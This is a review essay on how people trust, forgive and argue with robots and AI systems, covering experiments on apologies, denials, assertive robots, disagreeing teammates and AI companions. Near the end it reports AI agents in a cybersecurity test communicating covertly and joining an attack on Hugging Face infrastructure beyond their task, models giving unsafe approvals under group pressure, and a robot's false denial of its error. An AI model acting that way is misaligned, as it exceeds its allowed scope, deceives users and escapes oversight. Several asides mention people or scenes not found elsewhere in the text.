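*Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023) reports an experiment on industrial work in which 51 people solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a robot arm. The aim is to move four disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The robot pointed to each move and the participant carried it out, checking it against a printed solution and pressing an emergency button if the robot was wrong. Some participants read that the robot was a colleague named Paul, and others read that it was a tool, model PR-5.

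The robot made one error after at least three puzzles without any. In one version, it indicated the wrong position for a disk, as a person might. In the other, it broke the basic rule by directing a larger disk onto a smaller one. Roesler expected people to forgive the humanlike error more readily, especially in Paul.

Average trust fell from 85 to 64 out of 100, and neither the robot's name nor the type of error reliably changed the drop. Ratings of the robot's reliability fell from 94 to 66. This looks like an overreaction, because the shortest solution takes 15 moves, so the robot had directed at least 45 moves correctly before its first error, or about 98 per cent. Even if whole puzzles are counted instead of moves, it had succeeded in at least three out of four. People may have thought that a machine that goes wrong once has a fault and will go wrong again, which is a reasonable worry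 about a real robot arm.

Participants did find Paul easier to understand than PR-5 (3.02 against 2.59 on a four-point scale), although the two robots worked identically. Waytz and colleagues similarly found that people feel they understand a gadget better after describing it as human. Participants who saw the humanlike slip also thought better of the robot's purpose (a part of trust that concerns motives and good will) than those who saw the robot break the rule.

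The experiment can't settle whether people forgive humanlike robots more. Participants did not rate Paul as more human than PR-5 or find one type of error more understandable than the other, and Roesler recruited fewer people than planned. She also gave everyone five IDAQ items about technology, but used the scores only to check that the groups were similar. She could have tested whether high scorers lost less trust in Paul, which would have been more relevant to differences between people, but this would have needed a much larger sample.

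*The Impact of Anthropomorphic Cues and Explanations on Trust Formation* (2024) reports an experiment in which 54 participants searched houses in virtual reality on a simulated military mission, with a robot that communicated in either a humanlike or a machinelike way. Participants noticed the difference, but neither the robot's way of communicating nor an explanation of its error had a significant effect on how trust formed, fell or recovered.

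### Apologies, denials and promises from a warehouse robot

These experiments compare average reactions to different machines. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, asked instead whether people who see more of a mind in the same robot respond differently when it tries to regain their trust.

They recruited 400 Americans online to work in a virtual warehouse, where a robot fetched ten boxes. The participant compared each box's serial number with the one on a monitor and approved or rejected it, gaining a point for a correct decision and losing one for a mistake. For 80 participants the robot made no errors. For the other 320 it brought the wrong box three times, at boxes 3, 6 and 9. After each error, it reacted in one of four ways, with 80 people in each group:

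- It apologised: "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time."
- It denied the error, insisting that the box was correct and that something else had gone wrong.
- It promised to do better next time and get the right box.
- It stayed silent.

Participants rated the robot's capacity for experience and for agency after a short practice with it, before the task began. Esterwood and Robert expected both perceptions to help the robot regain trust. An apology expresses regret, so it should seem more sincere to someone who thinks the robot can feel regret. A promise depends on intentions, so it should be more convincing to someone who thinks the robot has them. Participants rated their trust before and after every error, and Esterwood and Robert analysed the change.

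The table shows how much that change varied with perceived experience. After an apology, for example, two people who differed by one point in how much experience they saw in the robot would typically differ by 0.44 points in their change in trust.

| Robot's response | Change in trust per point of perceived experience | Difference from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.44 | 0.29 (p = 0.025) |
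| Denial | 0.32 | 0.17 (p = 0.147) |
| Silence | 0.15 | – |
| Promise | −0.01 | −0.16 (p = 0.276) |

Esterwood and Robert conclude that perceived experience makes both apologies and denials more effective, but their evidence is weaker for denials. They base that claim on the slope between perceived experience and trust after a denial, which differs reliably from zero. But trust also tended to hold up better among people who saw more experience in the silent robot, so it is fairer to compare each slope with the one for silence. Only the slope for apologies differed reliably from it. The slopes for apologies and denials did not differ reliably from each other either, so it remains uncertain whether perceived experience makes denials more effective.

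Perceived agency had no reliable effect on any of the responses, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The researchers suggest that a robot that seems to act on its own intentions also seems more to blame, which could cancel out the benefit. People who were generally more trusting lost more trust after the errors, perhaps because they started with more.

Participants rated the robot's mind before it made any errors in the main task, so their reactions to those errors could not have affected the ratings. But Esterwood and Robert did not assign people to see more or less experience in the robot, and people who saw more may differ in other ways. For example, people who attribute feelings to a robot may also be quicker to accept an apology from anyone. A habit of giving high ratings is an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected the silent group just as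 much.

The researchers also replaced 296 people who failed attention checks, about 43 per cent of everyone who took part. Some of the checks came during the task, so they could have removed different kinds of people from different groups. The groups would then no longer be comparable, and even a small bias could account for a result with a p-value of 0.025.

If the finding is right, it is troubling for the calibration of trust. The robot brought the right box seven times out of ten whatever it said afterwards, and its apology gave no information about the next box. People who saw feelings in it therefore had no better reason than others to keep trusting it. The denial was false, so anyone it reassured was misled about the robot's mistake. Esterwood and Robert warn that an effective repair can lead people to trust a robot that cannot do the job. They also note that a friendlier manner could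 make a robot seem more capable of feeling, and that critics would call this deception.

The experiment does not show that anyone overtrusted the robot. The researchers compared trust before and after each error but did not compare it with the robot's accuracy, and people who heard nothing after an error may have lost more trust than three errors in ten justified. Trust also mattered little to people's scores, because anyone could get full marks by checking every serial number, even without trusting the robot. A version in which checking took time could test whether people who see feelings in a robot are more likely to skip checks after an apology and let wrong boxes through.

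### Broken promises and real improvement

Promises might have done so badly among people who saw feelings in the warehouse robot because it broke its promise at box 6 and again at box 9. If so, we would expect the effects of the robot's responses to change from the first error to the third, but Esterwood and Robert found no reliable sign that they did. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites another experiment, in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that hadn't responded to its failure. The extra loss is reasonable, since a broken promise is evidence that the robot's promises are unreliable as well as its work.

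Apologies and other verbal attempts to repair trust seem to have limited effect after repeated errors. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. It also describes an earlier experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which no strategy brought trust back to its original level. The robot kept making errors, which may have left no time for trust to recover, but would also have made a full recovery hard to justify.

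According to *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), demonstrations that a machine has improved have raised trust above its starting level, whereas no purely verbal strategy has fully restored trust after repeated violations. This is encouraging, because improvement is a good reason to trust a machine more. The paper also cites a less reassuring result by Bluvstein and colleagues, in which agents that corrected their own errors seemed more humanlike and more capable than agents that made none. Self-correction is a useful skill, but the comparison may be unfair to agents that made no errors, since they had no chance to show it.

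### Apologies from chatbots and AI doctors

Language models can produce a fluent apology for almost any mistake, and users often can't easily check the corrected answer. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil. The doctor's advice conflicted with what participants already knew, and their average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 out of 7. Participants then read a longer version of the conversation, in which the doctor blamed either itself or the user for the error and offered either sympathy or detailed information. Half saw a doctor with a humanlike appearance, and half saw an ordinary chat window.

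Trust rose to 3.88, so people regained about a third of what they had lost. Every version included some attempt at repair, so we can't know how much trust would have returned without one. The humanlike doctor scored slightly higher than the chat window (4.03 against 3.72). Almost all of this difference appeared in the versions with sympathy, where the humanlike doctor scored 4.26 against 3.72. In the versions that gave information instead, the two scored about the same.

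The results on blame matter more for calibration. The chat window regained less trust when it blamed the user for providing too little information (3.49) than when it admitted retrieving inaccurate information (3.96). The humanlike doctor regained about as much trust by blaming the user (4.06) as by admitting fault (4.01). A humanlike appearance may therefore let a machine shift responsibility to the user and still regain as much trust, and a patient who accepts the blame has less reason to question the next advice.

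This pattern may not hold generally. *Who's Sorry Now* cites an earlier study by Kim and Song that found the opposite: humanlike agents restored trust better when they took the blame, and machinelike agents when they placed it elsewhere. Both effects could be real if they depend on the setting, but a designer couldn't predict from these two studies which would apply to a new system.

*Who's Sorry Now* tested which apologies people prefer. Its 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot got a reservation time wrong, suggested careers based on a gender stereotype, or invented a reference to a research article. They then chose between pairs of apologies: a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation of the cause, or an expression of concern about the harm. Explanations were the most popular overall, but concern was the most popular after the stereotyped career suggestions, where some participants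 thought the explanation sounded like an excuse.

Unfortunately, participants did not reliably prefer any one apology for the invented reference, even though the explanation for this error was the most useful of all. The chatbot said it had produced text from patterns in its training data without checking it in real time. Someone who understood this would know to look up the next reference too. SAM's rising voice gave the students at the periscope much the same benefit.

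Preferences also varied from person to person. People who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to choose expressions of concern, and those who most wanted to understand and control chatbots were more likely to choose explanations, as the three-factor theory's motive to understand would suggest. People who saw less agency in chatbots were also more likely to choose concern, the opposite of what would be expected if concern appealed only to people who saw a mind behind it. However, participants chose the reply they liked best for a fictional user, which may not be the reply that changes their own trust.

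### Misunderstandings with human and AI teammates

Teammates also fail by communicating badly. In *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (2025), 126 young adults each planned and wrote astronomy articles for social media with a partner. The partner was either an AI based on the language model DeepSeek or a person working with the researchers. Following a script, the partner sometimes left out important information, for example by answering only part of a proposal, and sometimes made vague remarks such as "You should know what I mean".

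Vague remarks were associated with lower trust than omissions were, perhaps because people can spot a missing answer and ask for it, but may not realise they have misread a vague one. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation larger with the AI. If this small increase is real, people may give a vague human the benefit of the doubt but take an AI's vagueness as a sign that it hasn't understood. Overall, people did not trust the AI reliably less than the human.

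There are good reasons not to build on this result. In their summary, the researchers attribute the loss of trust to omissions by the AI, but in their analysis they suggest that vague remarks were the cause. They also report that every participant encountered both kinds of misunderstanding but answered the trust questions only once, at the end, so it is hard to see how the researchers could link a rating to one kind or the other. And because the script always put the partner at fault, the result does not apply to disputes in which neither side is plainly wrong.

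## Experiments on disagreement between people and machines

In many disagreements neither side is plainly wrong. An analyst who weighs the evidence differently from an AI can ignore it, give in, argue, compromise or take offence. Researchers have staged such disagreements in simulated streets, an imagined railway station, an imagined kitchen and an online chat. They have learned a fair amount about how reactions depend on the machine, but much less about how they depend on the person.

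### A robot that disagrees about threats

The experiment closest to the theory of tool and teammate models comes from the same research group. In *Compromise in Human-Robot Collaboration for Threat Assessment*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2024) had 87 people use several cues to judge how threatening urban scenes were in an immersive simulation. A robot partner gave its own assessment, and the researchers designed the scenes so that it usually disagreed with the participant. The participant then made a final assessment, either keeping their original judgment or moving towards the robot's.

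In their 2026 article, Matthews and colleagues describe four ways the robot communicated. In one comparison version, it sent a single message about how it worked, and in the other, it stated that it meant well. In the third version, participants could start a scripted dialogue in which the robot justified its assessment. In the fourth, they had the same option and also heard the robot's "inner speech", the reasoning that had led to its view. The researchers also varied whether the robot made a concession after a dialogue. They expected dialogue and inner speech to increase both trust and compromise.

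Participants were generally open to compromise, especially when the robot reported a threat in a scene that looked safe. This makes sense if missing a real threat is worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose ignoring a bomb would do 100 units of harm and clearing a harmless street would do 5. Clearing the street is then better whenever the chance of a bomb is above 5/105, or about 5 per cent. A warning that raises someone's estimate from 2 to 10 per cent should change her decision, but reassurance that lowers it from 60 to 20 per cent should not. People may also have assumed that a robot's sensors could detect dangers they couldn't see.

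Dialogue and inner speech had the opposite of the intended effect. Participants who could talk with the robot compromised less and trusted it less than those who only received a message about its workings or its good intentions. This didn't necessarily make their decisions worse, because moving towards the robot's view would have made a correct assessment less accurate.

### Why dialogue might do harm

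Matthews and colleagues explain this by distinguishing performance trust from relationship trust. They designed the dialogue to raise performance trust, but think it did more to lower relationship trust. On this account, a robot that argues its case seems more like a person, and if it contradicts its partner in scene after scene, it seems like an obstructive person. Participants in the comparison groups saw a tool working under difficult conditions and made allowances for it.

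Matthews and colleagues arrived at this explanation after an unexpected result, and other explanations fit that result equally well. The robot's reasons may have been unconvincing. Someone who hears only that a street is dangerous may assume the robot has good evidence, then lose confidence on learning what the evidence is. The drop in trust would then have been justified, however human the robot seemed. In a scripted dialogue, the robot also can't answer an objection that the writers didn't foresee. And participants who argue have to put their own reasons into words, which may make them surer of those reasons.

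Dialogue may not have lowered trust at all, since both comparison groups received a message that could itself raise it. A statement of good intentions did improve collaboration in the simulated mission with US Air Force pilots. Because no group heard only the robot's assessments, we can't tell how much of the gap came from dialogue lowering trust and how much from the messages raising it. The sample was also small, with about 22 people per version of the robot if each participant met only one.

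A follow-up could give one group the robot's reasons in conversation and another group the same reasons in a written report. If both groups trusted the robot equally little, weak reasons would be the likelier cause. If only the conversation lowered trust, the robot's humanlikeness would be the likelier cause, and trust should then fall most among people with high IDAQ scores.

### Robots that think aloud while cooperating

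Inner speech is the silent talk that helps people control their behaviour, make decisions and keep things in mind, according to *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance* (2025). A robot's inner speech has to be audible to affect anyone else. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021) describes a typical test, in which a person and a robot lay a virtual table together following rules of etiquette. The person makes requests and watches what the robot does. The robot thinks aloud in the experimental session but not in the control session. Pipitone and Chella (2021), in *What robots want?*, also studied a robot that talks to itself while it cooperates with people.

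Thinking aloud seems to help in this kind of setting. The dietary-guidance paper reports that, in the team's earlier work, a robot seemed more alive and more intelligent to people who heard its self-talk. Matthews and colleagues cite other studies in which inner speech increased trust and cooperation when a robot received conflicting instructions, encouraged people to reason about practical matters, and supported learning in medical training.

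The most likely reason for the contrast is what the robot's thoughts are about. At the virtual table, the person is in charge. If she asks for a fork in the wrong place and the robot talks to itself about etiquette, she learns why it has hesitated. In the threat experiment, the robot is in effect arguing that the listener is mistaken. Matthews and colleagues also point out that the cooperative studies used physical robots, and suggest that what sort of partner people take the robot to be may depend on whether it has a body as well as on whether its role is cooperative or adversarial.

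The studies also measured different things. Thinking aloud might make a robot seem cleverer without helping it persuade anyone. The negative result still deserves some weight, because Chella and Pipitone, who carried out much of the favourable research, also worked on the threat experiment and had good reason to expect inner speech to help.

### Robots that claim to know best

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) compared two ways for a robot to persuade a human partner to do a shared task its way. The robot either gave a command stating what it intended to do or said, "I think I know the best way of doing the task." The command made people significantly more likely to adapt to the robot, and they trusted it about as much as people in the baseline condition did.

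When the robot claimed to know best, 79 per cent of participants adapted to it, but the claim lacked the command's positive effect on adaptation and trust. One participant complained that "he thinks that he knows better than me". Another wondered whether the robot knew a better way or "was programmed to oppose me".

The paper attributes the result to disbelief, because some participants doubted that the robot knew the best way. Their remarks also sound like offence at a conceited colleague, and they called the robot "he". Someone can feel both. A few comments can't show how common either reaction was, and the participants may have said "he" only because it was convenient, as the crews with the synthetic pilot may have done.

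### Robots that want people to move

People and robots can also conflict over goals instead of facts. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) reports two online experiments on such conflicts. In one, 61 people imagined putting luggage into station lockers while a cleaning robot needed the space. In the other, 93 people imagined getting their kitchen ready for a party while a robot needed to vacuum it. Participants watched short videos of several robots, then read what the robot did or said and chose to move at once, move, finish their own task first or refuse.

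The robots made their request in 15 ways in each experiment. Some were friendly, such as an appeal, an apology or thanks, and others were forceful, such as a command, a threat, the same demand repeated three times or driving up close. Each participant rated five of these approaches, so each received an average of only 20 ratings at the station and 32 in the kitchen.

Babel and colleagues found that forceful robots persuaded fewer people to move, and that people disliked them, trusted them less and feared them more. The researchers had expected these robots to be disliked but effective. At the station, 86 per cent said they would interrupt their task for a robot that offered to thank them publicly. Only 41 per cent would do so for one that grew louder until bystanders noticed, and 11 per cent would refuse to move at all. The command "Step aside!" worked no better than waiting in silence. People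 were less willing to move in their own kitchens, where about 46 per cent would give way to a friendly request and about 26 per cent to a forceful one. Nine participants said they would respond to a forceful robot by switching it off.

At the station, people who thought a forceful robot had more power than they did were more likely to give way (a correlation of 0.61), but in the kitchen they were less likely to (−0.44). Babel and colleagues had suspected that people would resist dominance more at home, where a robot is a kind of servant, than in public, where it represents a cleaning company. However, one of the questions about power was who had asserted themselves, and the answer depends partly on whether the person gave way.

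Participants weren't more accepting of a robot that looked human. At the station, they accepted threats, appeals and apologies more readily from a human cleaner than from any of the three robots. Pepper, a humanoid, seemed the most human of the robots but also the most uncanny. Of the robots, people most readily allowed the Roomba to bump into their luggage. Perhaps people tolerate a nudge from a tool that they would resent from something more like a person. But a Roomba is also small, and people don't expect it to hurt them.

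These results all describe what people said they would do. Babel and colleagues cite an experiment in which a real robot, small and assertive, tried to negotiate its way through a doorway without speaking. People respected its right of way only about half the time. Many were concentrating on getting through quickly, and some wished the robot had asked.

### Resistance to robots in authority

People seem to dislike robots giving them orders or having authority over them, even when the request is reasonable. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment by Roubroeks and others in which people had more negative thoughts about a robot's command than about its suggestion, particularly when the robot's goals differed from their own. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), which Matthews and colleagues cite, Saunderson and Nejat studied how authority affects a robot's power to persuade.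 People object that a robot has no legitimate claim to authority, would dominate humans and would take away their autonomy. They have similar worries about AI that makes decisions in healthcare.

A fear of domination makes most sense if the robot has something like a will. The other two objections don't require it to have one. A patient who thinks the AI has no more of a mind than a thermometer may want a doctor to decide on her treatment because a doctor can be held to account.

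Another experiment that Babel and colleagues cite gives better evidence that humanlikeness matters. A humanlike robot that tried to influence people's choices provoked more reactance, the urge to resist pressure, than a persuasive message on a computer screen. This may be because people take offence more easily at something that seems human, but a robot in the room may also be harder to ignore than a line of text.

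People sometimes give in to robots. Babel and colleagues note that robots' commands were effective in studies modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority tells people to do something they find objectionable. In *Robots to the rescue*, Gummerum, Hernandez Garcia and Cangelosi (2025) tested gentler pressure by giving 172 people a standard test of risk-taking. The player pumps up a balloon on a screen, earns more with each pump, and loses the money if the balloon bursts. Some played alone, some with a robot that encouraged them and some with one that discouraged them. The discouraging robot made young adults take fewer risks. Whether they were right to listen depends on whether they would otherwise have pumped too much or too little.

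### AI as a partner or a rival

People may experience the same disagreement differently depending on whether the machine seems to be working with them or against them. Ansari and Ghasemaghaei (2026), in *Partner or Rival?*, tested this in an experiment with 432 employees. They compared low and high conflict between the AI and the person's judgement, AIs with cooperative goals and AIs that were competitors, and critical and less important decisions.

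Greater conflict led to more cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas. For instance, a loan officer may believe both that she is a good judge of applicants and that the AI is usually right, but it is hard to keep believing both when the AI flatly contradicts her. People who felt more dissonance also tended to have less motivation to understand the problem thoroughly, less social motivation and more AI aversion, a reluctance to rely on AI. If this is right, people become least willing to examine the evidence when the disagreement is greatest, which is when they would learn most from doing so.

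In critical decisions, people found conflict with the AI more uncomfortable when it was a competitor than when it was a partner. When little was at stake, they felt about the same in either case.

In the doctoral thesis *Cooperator or Competitor?*, Ansari (2025) ran two experiments with 759 participants and found that a more capable AI can make disagreement worse. A competing AI caused more dissonance in critical decisions if it was fast, and in other decisions if it was confident of its accuracy. With a cooperative AI, speed and confidence reduced dissonance. Engineers therefore can't assume that people will take an AI's objections better as the AI improves. The thesis and the later article largely overlap and may share participants, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

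The researchers controlled how much the AI disagreed, but they couldn't control how much dissonance people felt. The evidence that conflict causes dissonance is therefore stronger than the evidence for the later steps, from dissonance to motivation and aversion. For example, someone who already dislikes AI may both avoid it and feel more discomfort when it contradicts her. People can also see an AI as a competitor without seeing a mind in it, as a weaver might have seen a power loom.

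### Contrarian teammates who pass as human

In all of these experiments, people knew they were dealing with a machine, or at least had no reason to think otherwise. But in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), nobody told the 905 participants that one or two of their teammates might be AI. They worked in teams of three on one of three tasks: ranking items for survival in the cold, resolving an ethical dilemma about a self-driving car, or creative writing. The teams discussed the task by text for ten minutes, under the names Kevin, Stuart and Bob.

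Some AI teammates were supportive, encouraging others and looking for consensus. Others were contrarian, questioning and challenging what people wrote. There were 278 participants in all-human teams, 361 with one AI teammate and 266 with two.

Participants were poor at telling which teammates were AI. Contrarian AI teammates lowered both the quality of the discussion, as judged by outside raters, and psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being humiliated or punished. Supportive AI teammates improved the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for each participant's ability to detect AI.

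The contrarian and supportive teammates differed in tone as well as in how often they objected, so we can't conclude that people handle disagreement badly or that AI should be agreeable. Yan and colleagues found that emotional and relational language explained part of the effect on discussion quality, though little of the effect on psychological safety. A teammate who disagreed warmly might have done less damage. A less comfortable discussion can also lead to a better answer, so these two outcomes don't show whether the contrarians made decisions worse.

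Most participants didn't know that there was a machine, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when they see a machine as human. It is more useful as a baseline. Researchers could repeat it and tell half the teams that the contrarian is an AI, to see whether it then does less harm. Any harm that remained in those teams would show how far people still treat a known machine as they treat a person, and the researchers could check whether it was greatest among people with high IDAQ scores.

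### Who argues, yields or takes offence

A few researchers have looked for traits that predict how people respond when a machine disagrees with them. Mondrus and Tov-Nachlieli (2025) studied US employees who use AI at work, and linked their personality traits and their appraisals of AI to how they cope when they conflict with it. In the psychology of stress, an appraisal is a person's judgement of whether something threatens her and whether she can deal with it. Two employees using the same AI could therefore cope differently if one sees its objection as a threat to her job and the other sees it as a second opinion. Matthews and colleagues cite the study among research on workers who see AI as a threat.

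In *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making*, Francis Xavier, Hughes and Korunka (2026) start from the observation that people differ in whether they revise a judgement after hearing from an AI, and examine traits including mindfulness and confidence in one's own creativity. Babel and colleagues measured attitudes to robots and previous experience with them, but found that no participant characteristics usefully predicted who would accept the station robot's behaviour or give way to it. With 61 participants, they could have missed weak or moderate effects. In the kitchen experiment, they added questionnaires on personality, empathy and how people usually handle conflict.

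None of this work directly links dispositional anthropomorphism to how people handle disagreement with a machine. The experiments support such a link only by inference, and each inference includes an untested step.

| Finding | What would also have to be true |
|---|---|
| Dialogue and inner speech reduced compromise with the threat-assessment robot (Matthews and colleagues) | The talking robot seemed more human, above all to people who anthropomorphise readily |
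| Forceful robots met more refusal than friendly ones (Babel and colleagues) | People who anthropomorphise readily take force from a robot more personally |
| Conflict with a competing AI caused more dissonance in critical decisions (Ansari and Ghasemaghaei) | People who anthropomorphise readily are more likely to see an AI as a rival |
| Undisclosed contrarian AI lowered psychological safety (Yan and colleagues) | People who anthropomorphise readily react in the same way to an AI they know about |

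A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would first measure how strongly each person tends to see machines as human, then have people disagree with a machine whose accuracy the researchers control, and record what each person does. They would have to count the different reactions separately, because opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. If half of the high scorers yielded too often and the other half refused to listen, their average compromise could look normal, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the trait made no difference.

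### When nobody disagrees

A lack of conflict can be a bad sign. Suppose that a person and an AI each get 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If they answer independently, they will typically both be right in 64 cases, both be wrong in 4 and disagree in 32. They can then recheck the cases where they disagree, and 94 per cent of the answers they agree on are correct (64 out of 68). If one always goes along with the other, they agree in all 100 cases, but 20 of those answers are wrong and there are no disagreements to show which cases need rechecking.

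Real people and AI systems share some blind spots, so their agreement is usually less reassuring than this. People may not notice the problem. Matthews and colleagues cite a study in which working with an AI improved people's decisions, but they still overestimated how well they had done.

The arithmetic is the same whichever of the two gives way, and AI systems often do. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of 19 AI models as members of small teams. In the tests of conflict, a teammate on the same side pushed hard for its own way of dividing things up and threatened to leave. The model's instructions were to seek the highest combined score for both sides. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic asked what the teammate needed in 99 per cent of runs, but then accepted its weaker offer in 81 per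 cent. They fully passed only 14 per cent of the tests.

Greater ability did not make models firmer. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which did badly in most other respects, had the highest score for handling conflict, at 53 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8. But giving way did less harm than these scores suggest, because the scoring rewarded firmness and the agreements preserved most of the joint value. The results also may not apply to disagreements with people about facts, because the teammate followed a fixed script and the conflict was over how to split things.

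The leading models were much firmer about safety and passed at least 93 per cent of tests in which a teammate pushed for a dangerous shortcut. In larger teams, however, group pressure led to more unsafe approvals. Wu and colleagues also describe an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with one another. They then joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had recognised that this was outside the task. METR, which evaluates AI systems, attributed their participation partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

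An AI that yields is pleasant to work with, which makes it hard to notice when it has stopped objecting. If the guard at the checkpoint insists that a van is harmless and the AI withdraws its warning, she may think they both judged the van harmless when only she did. Making the AI object to everything would be a poor remedy, given how the contrarian teammates affected discussion. It would be better to record the guard's judgement and the AI's before either sees the other's, so that any disagreement stays on record even if one of them later gives way.

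## Chat records, interviews and reports from everyday use

People who argue with a robot in a laboratory may leave after an hour and never see it again. Outside the laboratory, owners live with a machine for years, soldiers use one near live explosives, and users of companion apps choose the character they talk to. But evidence from everyday use seldom includes the machine's accuracy or the user's traits, so researchers can rarely tell from it whether trust was deserved or who was most likely to misplace it.

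### Robot vacuum cleaners and bomb-disposal robots

In *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007), Ja-Young Sung, Lan Guo and two colleagues studied enthusiastic owners of Roomba robot vacuums, many of whom had named their Roomba or called it "he" or "she". Owners who felt close to the robot enjoyed cleaning more, showed it to other people and worked to adapt their homes to it.

Owners who move a chair so that the robot won't get stuck are handling its errors in a way that experiments rarely allow. They change the room so that they can keep using a robot they don't trust to cope by itself. Affection may make people more willing to do this, but spending an afternoon clearing cables for a robot might equally make them fond of it. Owners who stopped using theirs after a week would probably have given different accounts.

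Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists for her doctoral thesis, *The Quiet Professional* (2013). They described their robots as tools, yet some gave them names and felt angry or sad when one was destroyed. The specialists said these feelings did not affect their decisions. Carpenter worried that such feelings might, because an operator who hesitates to risk a robot may endanger a person instead.

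Operators can be sad about losing a robot without having seen a mind in it, because their team may then have to send a person towards the next bomb. They are also expected to stay calm in their work, which gives them a motive to deny that affection sways them. Mission records would be a better check if they showed whether operators held back named robots from risks they took with unnamed ones.

Neither study measured people's general tendency to anthropomorphise. These robots also gave no advice, so fondness for them could not lead anyone to believe a wrong answer, as fondness for a chatbot could.

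### How messages to chatbots change

In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) used records from a free website where about 210,000 people tried out language models between April and August 2023. They kept about 295,000 conversations after removing those that were not in English or looked automated. They counted words such as "please", "thanks" and "you" in each successive message, and measured each message's length and readability.

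Users' second messages were shorter and simpler than their first, and contained "please" and "you" more often. Thanks became more common up to the fourth message. The researchers conjecture that people write the first message with a machine in mind, then begin to write as they would to a person after reading a fluent answer.

Much of this could happen without any change in how people see the machine. A follow-up can be short because the first message has already explained the task, and there is nothing to thank a chatbot for until it has answered. "Please" became rarer again after the second message, which doesn't look like a lasting switch. The researchers also compared all first messages with all second messages, so the first group includes people who left after one reply. If chatty people stay longer, later messages will look more human even if no one has changed. Comparing messages only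 within conversations that continued would avoid this problem.

The records also contain conflicts that arose in ordinary use, outside any experiment. Schneider and colleagues read 500 conversations that an automatic filter had flagged for abusive, violent or sexual language. Users had usually asked for such content or provoked it, but some got angry because the chatbot refused a request or answered badly. One user asked how Spotify stores a certain file, and the chatbot replied that it had no access to that information. The user then insulted it and told it to "consider learning more".

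A machine's admission that it doesn't know something helps people calibrate their trust in it, but here a user responded with an insult. The user may not have meant it sincerely, since people also swear at printers, and the logs can't settle this because they are anonymous and nobody asked the users what they thought of the machine.

*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compares 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all taken from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving ChatGPT to infer it. For example, a user might paste in a clumsy letter without adding "correct the grammar".

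People talk this way to a colleague who knows the job. It is also a sensible way to use a model that has become better at guessing, so the change may reflect well-calibrated trust more than a belief that the model has a mind. People who publish their chats may not be typical users, and those who shared them in 2025 may differ from those who did in 2023.

### Arguments with AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a lasting character, such as a friend or a partner. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?*, began with 146 complaints from users on Reddit, TikTok and four Chinese platforms. They left out playful quarrels and kept conflicts that the user found distressing or unacceptable. The largest group, 37 posts, concerned tolerance and equality. In one, a companion told a lesbian user that it would be better if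 she tried being bisexual.

Many of the posts included advice, such as taking a gentler tone, playing a different character or steering the companion towards an apology. The complaints show that some users take offence at a machine they chose themselves, and then try to repair the relationship instead of deleting the app. We can't tell from them how common such quarrels are, because people post about the ones they remember.

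Through social media and word of mouth, the researchers next recruited 22 people who already used the companion apps Character.AI and Talkie. For a week, they worked through disputes based on the complaints, for $2 each. Whenever they asked, a browser extension suggested four replies, drawn at random from eight approaches. They used its suggestions 919 times.

| Approach | Times chosen |
|---|---|
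| Moral reasoning or lecturing | 198 |
| A concrete proposal | 177 |
| Appeal to both sides' interests | 136 |
| Gentle persuasion | 118 |
| Appeal to rules or agreements | 114 |
| Anger | 73 |
| Threats or ultimatums | 62 |
| Stepping outside the role | 41 |

All 22 people tried a soft approach at some point, and 12 tried a hard one. Several were gentler with characters playing a mother or girlfriend than with one playing an arrogant rich man. One woman said she threatened to leave her AI partner until he backed down, then was affectionate and made up with him.

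Stepping outside the role is the most revealing approach, although people used it least. One participant was arguing with a character who had called her blind for bumping into him. She sent a note in brackets asking to change the topic or the tone, the companion agreed, and the character later apologised when she asked him to. In one conversation, she treated the companion both as a rude man and as a program that takes instructions. Matthews and colleagues concede that switching this quickly would make their theory of tool and teammate models hard to test.

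Participants settled 258 of the 274 disputes. The researchers had told them to count a dispute as settled when the companion changed its behaviour, apologised and showed respect for their values, while they kept those values unchanged. Disputes in which the companion changed the participant's values therefore didn't count as settled, so the figure mainly shows how readily companions yield, rather than how well participants handled disagreement.

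Dealing with a companion was not always pleasant, even when it gave way. Some participants found it tiring to repeat the same boundary, and one was frightened when a companion would not give way. Others felt freer than they would with a person, because a companion does not hold grudges. Xiao and colleagues argue that the burden of repair falls on the user, since a companion can forget what it agreed to and can apologize on request. Such an apology is poor evidence that the next conversation will go better.

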